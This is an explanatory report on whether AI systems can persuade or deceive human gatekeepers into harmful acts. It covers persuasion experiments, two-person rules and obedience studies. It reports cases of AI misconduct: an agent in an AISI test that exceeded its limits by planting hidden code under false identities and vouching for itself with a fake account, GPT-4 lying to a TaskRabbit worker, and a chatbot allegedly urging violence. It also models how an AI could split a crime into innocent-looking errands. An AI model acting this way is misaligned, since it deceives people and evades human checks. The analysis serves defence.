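Policy opinions have no correct answer, so those experiments can't show how often an AI talks people out of a true belief. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* used a quiz instead. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-choice questions, while human persuaders earned money for steering them to an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The AI persuader was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

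Quiz takers chose a wrong answer 45.7 percent of the time when an AI argued for it and 35.4 percent when a paid human did. These figures overstate the effect of the deception, because people also make mistakes on their own. Quiz takers with no partner got 70.2 percent of questions right. Accuracy was about 15 points lower, at 55.1 percent, when an AI argued for the wrong answer, and about eight points lower when a human did. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found a smaller advantage over humans in deception and no significant advantage overall.

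Individuals varied enormously. Over the whole quiz, some people went along with Claude on one question in ten and others on every question.

People also became less compliant as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, mainly when it was arguing for wrong answers. Among quiz takers who stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, overall compliance then fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. Compliance did not change significantly after the same experience with a human persuader.

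This learning may depend on people finding out that the AI was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people hold five conversations with an AI about reasoning questions. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them only 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48 percent of the time, no less often than an AI that had always been right.

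An officer who receives a false warning of attack may not learn that it was false until it is too late. Instructors could give staff this feedback in training by sending them deceptive messages and later revealing which ones were false.

An AI may be more persuasive over a longer relationship than these short exchanges suggest, especially if people don't suspect they are talking to one. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners. They thought both were human, but one was an AI. The AI got 46 percent of them to comply with a request, while the human operators got 18 percent. That is a difference of about six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

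### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment in the Oxford and AI Security Institute series measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus. Some first talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

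Much of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts rather than from persuading more people to give. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. That smaller difference is more relevant to weapons, because a gatekeeper usually has to either carry out the whole act or refuse.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which an AI tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

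But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was significantly different from zero, although with so few conditions the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. Giving people information about the issue was one of the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while most of its effect on signing came from those who did.

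This makes it harder to infer from opinion studies that an AI could talk an unwilling gatekeeper into acting. It offers less reassurance about people who already sympathise with an AI's stated cause but have not yet acted on it.

How persuasive a model is also depends on the topic. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. Their experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. The manipulative conversations outperformed the cards most clearly in finance, the only topic where they led more people to commit part of their bonus.

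In some conversations the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the policy conversations, these techniques appeared in 30.3 percent of replies, against 8.8 percent when the model had the same goal but no such instruction. The two versions were usually about equally persuasive, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. So an AI that pressures people is not necessarily more effective than one that chats pleasantly, and staff who have learned to watch for obvious pressure might miss the more effective approach.

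One experiment with a larger sum found no significant effect on donations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, those who discussed it with another person gave £28.30, and those who got no advice gave £30.40. These differences were not statistically significant, even though participants rated the AI's advice as far more convincing than the humans'. This suggests that people can find an AI very convincing without measurably changing what they do. However, the AI had no instructions to raise or lower donations, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI trying to persuade people would have failed.

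### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the Oxford and AI Security Institute researchers followed up with their participants. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. People in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers detected no lasting effect on how much they gave.

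*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment, in which 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that tried to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. The shift in their judgements was larger after two weeks than at first, though their views on how much punishment was appropriate didn't shift. This differs from the previous finding, but both could be true, since an effect could last for weeks and still fade within months.

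Decay of the persuasive effect would be a real obstacle to a plan that needed an insider to stay committed for a year, unless the AI kept talking to them. None of these studies tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect. Later decay hardly matters for an act that takes five minutes. The follow-ups also didn't measure the effect during the first day, which is the period that matters for a rule that makes people wait overnight before acting.

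### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Some of these results suggest that persuasion through short text conversations is approaching a limit. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points to the AI's effect. If the logarithmic relationship continued, tripling the number again to 111 would add about four more, but the AI would have to make a claim every eight seconds in a 14-minute conversation. To reach an effect of 30 points, it would need to make roughly 2,800 claims, more than anyone could read in that time.

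Human skill also seems to make only a small difference to persuasion. The elite debaters had years of competitive experience and were paid to prepare, yet their effect was only 3.6 points larger than that of people picked at random. In the petition experiments, the worst of the eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 points and the best, which combined all the others, raised it by 23.7. The spread would probably be wider if technique mattered enormously.

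On the other hand, measuring only humans would have suggested a limit of about 10 points, and the AI passed it. Its lead over the debaters was larger than their lead over random laypeople. The calculation about claims also assumes that future systems would persuade in the same way, by adding more facts. A better persuader might make fewer claims and choose them well. o3 failed to do this when it had to find out for itself what the target knew. It did much better when it could see people's views, which suggests that a system could persuade more effectively with this skill, or with access to someone's private messages.

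The experiments also did not test most of the methods a determined AI might use. The persuaders were strangers who communicated by text, usually for less than 15 minutes. They could not offer money or control what else the person read. The week-long study relaxed one of these limits and found a large advantage for the AI, though in very few people.

Evidence on whether more capable models are more persuasive is mixed. The quiz researchers cite earlier work in which each generation of models was more persuasive than the last. Akbulut and colleagues cite a large 2025 study in which how rich in facts a model's replies were mattered more than the model's size or how well it tailored its arguments. The case for a ceiling on persuasiveness is fairly good for a brief exchange of messages with a stranger, but much weaker for a system that can study someone for months.

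### What carries over to a gatekeeper

Signing a petition or giving 20 pence to a children's charity breaks no rule and may feel good, but a weapons gatekeeper would have to break the most important rule of the job, at the risk of prison and many deaths. The participants had also agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them to keep talking, whereas a gatekeeper can end the conversation.

No experiment published in 2026 appears to test whether an AI can persuade people to do something that is forbidden and requires a sacrifice. This is because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, so they use small stakes as a stand-in. The classic obedience experiments went further, but a human gave the orders.

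The closest AI result concerns petty cheating. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, describe a 2024 experiment in which people lied more for money after reading AI advice that encouraged dishonesty. According to Maier and colleagues, human advice of the same kind also increased lying. Persuading someone to help with mass killing is very different, because most people aren't tempted to do it and so have no temptation that the advice could excuse.

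Results about deception carry over better, because a deceived gatekeeper may believe that the rules require the act. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave an opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 percent of cases, and their accuracy in identifying the target fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent.

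The robot hardly needed to argue, because the participants were unsure of what they had seen. Those who stuck to their first judgement had been noticeably more confident in it. All participants were also free to fire if they thought the target was an enemy, so the robot only had to change their view of the facts. Their situation was closer to that of an officer who receives a false warning than to that of one who hears an argument for an unauthorised launch. This suggests that independent information would protect the officer better than strength of will, although a missile crew with strict procedures has much less discretion than these participants had.

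The other difficulty is that all of these studies report averages, while an attacker who can approach many people cares about the most persuadable person. Suppose that people's willingness to do some terrible thing follows a bell curve, and that only one person in a million is willing enough to do it. If an AI moves everyone half a standard deviation towards agreement, a moderate effect by the standards of psychology, the share who would do it rises about tenfold, to one in 95,000. Any particular gatekeeper would still almost certainly refuse.

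The true distribution may not be a bell curve, and persuasion doesn't affect everyone equally. If it works mainly on people who already sympathise, as it did with the petitions, it could increase the number of willing people by more than this. The increase could be close to zero if people have a firm resistance to killing that ordinary persuasion doesn't weaken.

Current experiments are too small to tell these possibilities apart. If researchers asked 6,923 people to do something terrible and all of them refused, they could say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one person in 2,300 would agree. To show that the rate was below one in a million, they would need about three million refusals in a row.

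## Cases in which AI systems got people to act, or tried to

Experiments can't test grave requests, so evidence about them has to come from unstaged events. The best documented one happened in July 2026 at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). During a cybersecurity test, AI agents (systems that work through a task on their own over many steps) began contacting people who didn't know about the test.

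### The AI Security Institute incident

AISI ran a hacking challenge for AI agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

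That agent had wrongly concluded that myNetwork, an open-source network-scanning program, was connected to its task. Anyone can propose a change to such a program, but it takes effect only if the program's maintainer accepts it. Under a false identity, the agent proposed a change containing hidden harmful code. It also emailed the maintainer and another developer, posing as other invented people.

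An outsider raised the alarm by posting a public warning about the code. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his CV. The agent denied that anything was wrong, then used a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, to agree with itself. Demir thought both accounts were human, and told Reuters that their replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and asking Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

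This can be read as a success for human gatekeepers. The agent could answer every objection and invent witnesses, yet it failed against a student and a maintainer who had none of the protection that surrounds a weapon. Demir's public warning also shows that one report can have a large effect, although the agent considered continuing under a new identity.

AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. Demir had no role in reviewing the program and came across the proposal by chance. AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but in Reuters' account Demir had already warned about it, so nobody knows whether the maintainer would have caught it without the warning. Checking the code also carried some risk. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026)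 describes a diagram from AISI's technical report which shows that the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a suspicious user tested the code.

Both readings fit the facts, but the matter was decided because Demir could examine the code. If he had had only people's statements about it to go on, he would have faced two apparently independent opinions against his own.

AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is outside this test, so the 10 runs in 122 are not a rate for AI systems in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with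 correct instructions. Willison, a software developer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this set-up attacked real targets.

A government body found and disclosed the behaviour, and Reuters checked Demir's account against archived messages and emails. This makes a publicity stunt unlikely here, although Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected such incidents were stunts to promote powerful products.

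It is also unclear whether the agent understood that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the site that hosted the program. Yet the agent apparently also concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. This matters more for judging whether it would knowingly deceive real people than for judging whether it could, since its messages made Demir doubt himself either way.

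### Paying people for errands

The best-known story of an AI hiring a person dates from 2023. As Vice and others told it, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then supplied the answer.

The testers' account, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much help the model had. Their prompt told it to hire a human and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher did all the clicking and typing. When the model reached a CAPTCHA it couldn't solve, it planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, and the researcher replaced that plan with a hint to ask the worker. The model did come up with the lie by itself. The last answer arrived too late to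 work, and the researchers stopped there.

The lie got most of the attention, but the worker had already done the main job without it. He had set up an online account for a stranger for $20, after asking only which email address to use.

In February 2026 two founders launched RentAHuman, a website on which AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. One founder claims the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, according to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*. heise online's *Rent a human* found that the requests ranged from plausible jobs to nonsense probably meant to add to the hype, and that humans had posted some of them.

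In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. About a third came through software channels, but people can use these too, so AI systems may not have posted all of them. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers, few of which were filled. The paper puts the share at 0.8 percent, although its count of 295 filled places works out at 2.4 percent. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker.

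Some requests were for real errands, such as delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, but a listing doesn't show that anyone did the job. One of the researchers applied for a task by following an Instagram page, as instructed, but was neither accepted nor paid. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing. At least one report describes a real payment, made by an agent that was helping to run a convention (WIRED, as summarised in Ground News' *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks*).

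There are therefore few recorded cases of completed physical errands. Many people were willing to do them. The typical listing attracted 29 applications, and the median pay on offer was $25. But the listings lacked requesters who would choose someone, follow the job through and pay. More reliable agents, or more serious customers, could change that quickly. An AI could also use an ordinary delivery or errand service, where it would look like any other customer, so public records probably miss some of these jobs.

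Workers on RentAHuman had little chance of finding out who they were working for. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including those who had posted through software, and workers saw only the task description. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 51 listings that the two researchers judged abusive and only one that was harmless. The rules detect signs of crude fraud, such as requests to create accounts in bulk, so they would be much less useful against a request that looks innocent on its own.

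### Attachment and delusion

Some people have allegedly acted on a chatbot's suggestions without being paid, after weeks of intense conversation. The case that best fits the persuasion argument involves Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man whose father sued Google in March 2026.

According to the complaint, as reported in the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, Gavalas was going through a divorce when he began talking to Google's Gemini chatbot about everyday matters in August 2025. By September the chatbot was calling him its husband. It allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. It then allegedly sent him to a storage facility near Miami airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, which was to become its body, and encouraged him to cause a "catastrophic accident" there. The suit says he went armed with knives and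 had instructions to leave no witnesses. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes his family's lawyers as writing, "Luckily, no truck arrived." A second trip two days later also failed. He killed himself on 2 October.

The Miami Herald says the suit doesn't include full transcripts, but the Wall Street Journal has reviewed some. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) reports that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in role play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but that the story then resumed. On the last day, Gemini directed him to a suicide hotline and also encouraged him to die. NDTV reports that Gemini tried to intervene at least 12 times and that Gavalas repeatedly steered the conversation back to the fiction. Google says that the chatbot identified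 itself as AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

It is certain that Gavalas died and that Gemini took part in the fantasy in long conversations with him. The evidence for the first trip that Jargon reported is what Gavalas told Gemini. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked a driver if a truck had come.

In other cases people did kill, but it is harder to tell how much the chatbot contributed. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let one suit continue, but he was deciding whether it duplicated the other, not what ChatGPT had caused. The complaint describes Soelberg as "more than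 ready to believe" in the delusional world.

The family of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman's delusions and helped him plan. The accused has pleaded not guilty. *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in September 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. If OpenAI is right, the gunman used ChatGPT as a tool for something he already wanted to do.

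A third case mainly concerns a failure to warn. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in 2025 for furthering violent activities, but did not alert the police. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* that she got around the ban with a second account. In February 2026 she killed eight people in British Columbia. The victims' families allege that ChatGPT was complicit, and OpenAI's chief executive has apologised for the company not alerting the police.

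These cases can't show how often chatbots move people to violence. Lawsuits follow the worst outcomes, and several of the people involved were already in crisis, so some might have acted anyway. There is also no evidence that any of these chatbots was pursuing a plan of its own. But if the complaint is accurate, the Gavalas case still lends some worrying support to the any-person version of the persuasion argument. Within about seven weeks of trying the chatbot's voice feature, a man with no known history of mental illness was waiting with knives for a truck. The mission failed because the truck didn't exist, but a system pursuing its own plan could have chosen an actual target.

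### What the helpers knew

Knowing what an act is for seems to affect whether people help far more than knowing that an AI is asking. Demir thought he was arguing with a human and opposed the change anyway, because he could see that it was harmful. By contrast, an AI agent called Kai Gritun introduced itself as an AI when it emailed one software maintainer in February 2026. Within days of its account's creation, 22 projects had accepted apparently ordinary code from it, according to an article on longform.social. A rule that AI systems must identify themselves might make people more careful with odd requests, but it would do little about requests that seem normal.

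The TaskRabbit worker and the thousands of applicants on RentAHuman show that people readily do harmless-looking errands for strangers. None of these cases shows someone who understood the situation knowingly helping an AI commit a grave crime for the AI's purposes. Gavalas comes closest. According to the lawsuit, he understood that the mission was violent but believed he was rescuing his wife from powerful enemies. An officer who launches a missile because of a false warning of attack would likewise understand the act but be mistaken about the circumstances, without being attached to an AI or showing any sign of delusion.

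An AI that can't find a willing accomplice might instead divide a crime into errands. *the threat of ai crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who hires a van at an AI's request, not knowing that it will be used in a terrorist attack. Lawyers call a person who unknowingly contributes to a crime in this way an innocent agent. The post predicts hundreds of crimes for which nobody is responsible. That prediction is speculative, but the basic point is sound, since a request to hire a van gives a person no reason to refuse.

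Dividing the task works only if every part looks innocent. Suppose that a plan needs *k* people, and that each has a chance *r* of noticing something wrong and reporting it. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − *r*)ᵏ.

If ten people each have a 1 percent chance of reporting their job, the plan goes unreported about 90 percent of the time. If one of the ten jobs is so strange that the person doing it would report it nine times out of ten, that figure falls to about 9 percent. Making the other nine jobs look more ordinary would barely raise it.

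Dividing a plan among workers also makes it more fragile. If each of ten workers has an 80 percent chance of doing their part properly, all ten succeed only about 11 percent of the time. The AI can hire replacements, but each one adds to *k*. Because no worker understands the whole plan, none can notice a mistake in it.

Somebody also has to perform the last step, which is often the hardest to disguise. A person ordered to launch a missile knows what they are being asked to do, however innocent the earlier errands were. But the purpose may be much less obvious to someone who receives vials by post and mixes them.

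## How much protection a second person gives

A plan that needs several people can fail if one of them notices something wrong. A two-person rule uses this by requiring two people for any dangerous act, both of whom know what they are guarding. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely work under such a rule, and the forces that guard Russia's weapons use a three-person version, according to Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. The protection depends on how likely each person is to comply with an improper request, and on whether they tend to comply with the same requests.

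### The chance that both comply

Suppose an AI tries to get two gatekeepers to carry out an unauthorised act, and each has a chance *p* of complying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both comply is *p*². If *p* is 10 percent, for example, the chance that both comply is 1 percent, so the second person cuts the risk tenfold.

In practice the decisions are unlikely to be independent. The correlation *r* is 0 if one person's decision reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always decide alike. The variance of a single yes-or-no decision is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying it by *r* gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the chance of both complying exceeds *p*². The chance that both comply is therefore

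*p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* still at 10 percent, the results are:

| Correlation | Chance that both comply | Chance that the second complies if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 1, the second person adds nothing.

Correlation matters even more when the gatekeepers are reliable. If *p* is 1 percent and the decisions are independent, a second person cuts the risk a hundredfold. With a correlation of 0.3, the risk falls only about threefold, from 1 percent to 0.31 percent. Better vetting still helps by lowering *p*, but at this level halving the correlation would reduce the risk about as much as halving *p*.

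A third person may add very little. Suppose that with probability *c* something happens that makes everyone comply, such as a convincing false report that they all believe, and that otherwise each person complies independently with probability *s*. The chance that all *n* people comply is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*s*ⁿ.

Setting *c* at 3.2 percent and *s* at 7 percent reproduces the middle row of the table. A third person lowers the risk only from 3.7 to about 3.2 percent, and a hundred more would barely change it, because the risk can't fall below *c*. The remaining risk is of a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

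### Repeated attempts and reports

An AI that fails with one pair of gatekeepers may be able to try another. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of winning over everyone whose consent the AI needs, and failure has no consequences, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63 percent.

As in the earlier model of an AI contacting strangers, suppose that a report ends the campaign. If someone reports each failed attempt with probability *d*, an attempt succeeds with probability *P*, ends in a report with probability *d*(1 − *P*), and otherwise, with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *P*), leaves the AI back where it started. If *S* is the chance of eventual success with unlimited attempts, then

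*S* = *P* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *P*)*S*,

and solving for *S* gives

*S* = *P* / (*P* + *d*(1 − *P*)).

With *P* at 1 percent and *d* at 50 percent, the AI has about a 2 percent chance of eventually succeeding. Even if people report only one failure in ten, that chance rises only to about 9 percent, however many attempts the AI makes.

Training people to resist has a much weaker effect if nobody reports. Halving *P* to 0.5 percent lowers the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds from 63 to 39 percent, but an AI that can keep trying will still succeed eventually. Once people report, halving *P* and doubling *d* are about equally useful. Doubling *d* may be easier, since a person who has refused only has to tell someone.

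A second gatekeeper is also a second person who could report the AI. Suppose again that each person complies 10 percent of the time, and that anyone who refuses has a 50 percent chance of reporting the attempt, independently of the other. An AI that keeps trying new gatekeepers until it succeeds or is reported has an 18 percent chance of success against single gatekeepers. Against pairs, its chance is 1.4 percent if the two people's decisions to comply are independent, and about 5 percent if those decisions have a correlation of 0.3.

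These figures depend on people recognising a bad request and on someone acting on the report. The limited evidence on reporting isn't encouraging. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97 percent of the culprits had already worried supervisors or coworkers, but the organisations ignored the signs. The study covered only attacks that took place, so it left out any that a report had prevented. Bunn and Sagan also describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants and told union colleagues to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. He was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

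People would probably report an outright request to misuse a weapon more often than a colleague's strange remark, because the request is much harder to dismiss. But a false order that looks genuine may go unreported.

### What makes people fail together

Two people who rely on the same information can make the same mistake, and each may assume the other has checked it. Both happened in April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. According to a timeline in The Virginian-Pilot, the lead pilot flew past the helicopters, mistook them for a Russian-made type Iraq used, and asked his wingman to identify them too. Three minutes earlier, the helicopters' identification signals had begun to appear on the screens of an American radar plane, but nobody aboard told either pilot.

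The wingman did not get a clear view of the helicopters. Air Force investigators, quoted by the congressional audit agency GAO, criticised him for not telling the lead pilot that he couldn't positively identify them. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, adds that the wingman said only that he saw two helicopters, and that each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly. The lead pilot's identification was wrong, and the wingman's apparent confirmation was not a second identification.

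Organisations can also assume that someone else is keeping watch. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in 2009, a counterterrorism task force had intercepted his emails to a foreign terrorist. Bunn and Sagan recount that the task force's San Diego and Washington offices each thought the other was monitoring his further messages, but neither was.

Two people may also comply together because the same person is pressuring both. In 2004, two managers had to work together to open the vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Thieves took the managers' families hostage and forced both managers to help steal £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. If both were honest, vetting could not have prevented this, since the thieves relied on the managers' wish to protect their families.

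Two insiders may also share a motive. In October 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, both Sikhs, assassinated her months after she had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because it would have damaged her reputation as a secular leader.

In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10 percent of crimes involved several insiders. This isn't an estimate of *r*, because many of the crimes probably needed only one person. But it is hard to reconcile with a survey they also cite, in which no nuclear security expert rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. In 1998, insiders at a large Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

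### Why adding guards can reduce security

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. He gave three reasons why extra guards could make a site less secure.

The first is that an extra component can cause all the others to fail. In an example quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan considers how many engines an airliner should have. A spare engine can keep the plane flying if another stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures bring down the whole plane. If each engine had an unrealistically high 10 percent chance of failing on a flight, and the plane could fly on any one engine, it would crash on 10 percent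 of flights with one engine, 8.2 percent with two, 11.5 percent with three and 15.1 percent with four. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

Adding a guard, like adding an engine, can create a new way to fail, because the guard gains access to whatever the site protects. In the database that Bunn and Sagan cite on insider conspiracies, guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. This problem applies much less to a two-person rule. If the rule works, the second person can block the act but can't complete it alone, so adding that person can't give one individual a new way to cause a disaster.

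Sagan's second reason, which he calls social shirking, does apply. People may become less careful when they know that someone else is checking. If shirking raised each person's chance of complying from 10 to 20 percent, both members of an independent pair would comply 4 percent of the time, which is still better than one careful person's 10 percent. The pair would be worse than that person only if shirking raised each member's chance above about 32 percent. If their decisions had a correlation of 0.3, that threshold would fall to about 22 percent.

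His third reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take greater risks. Sagan cites research finding that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away. He also blames overcompensation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the company that made its booster rockets supported delaying the launch because of the cold, then changed their minds when an official reminded them that each joint had a backup seal. The cold weakened both seals. A government that trusted its two-person rule might similarly let AI systems do more of the work that leads up to a nuclear decision.

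Bunn replied that Sagan had assumed the strength of these effects, and that no public data showed how strong they were. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each additional guard lowered everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the chance of stopping it peaks at 84 percent with two guards in Sagan's version and at about 92 percent with five in Bunn's, where it never falls to zero. Bunn also noted that a small force may not have enough people to run a two-person rule at all.

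Later work has supported parts of Sagan's argument without settling how large the effects are. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of his three hypotheses. *Redundancy and Reliability* formally models people who each prefer to leave the checking to others, and finds that a larger team can be less reliable than a smaller one. Bunn suggested measuring the effects in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, but warned that guards are probably less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

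### What people do when told to cause harm

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known studies of how far people obey an authority who tells them to hurt someone. An experimenter told each participant to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, 65 percent of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

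In another version of Milgram's experiment, actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of Milgram's conditions. Of the 740 participants, 43.6 percent went to the maximum shock. Eight factors influenced whether participants went that far, including group pressure to disobey, how legitimate the experimenter seemed and how far away he was.

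People still obey in experiments like these. In the standard condition of *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 participants pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. That is far below Milgram's maximum, so this rate isn't directly comparable with his.

Under a two-person rule, one refusal is enough to block the act. It may also encourage the other person to report what happened, or to hold out if someone tries again. A colleague's compliance could make both less likely.

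Charles Hofling's 1966 hospital experiment tested people whose position was closer to that of a trained gatekeeper. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He told each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug labelled with a daily maximum of 10. Hospital rules forbade telephone orders, and the drug wasn't on the ward's approved list, but 21 of the 22 nurses went to give it. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before any patient received it.

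About half of those 21 said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the excessive dose, and the rest had assumed that a doctor's order must be safe. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if a nurse refused. If staff break a rule every week, breaking it for a bad reason is unlikely to stand out.

Of 33 other nurses and students who only read about the situation, 31 said they would have refused. Most were students, they worked or trained at a different hospital, and they had no impatient doctor on the phone, so the size of the gap between their answers and what the nurses in the real situation did is unreliable. The gap still gives an organisation another reason to doubt gatekeepers who are sure they would resist, as some were before losing the AI-box game.

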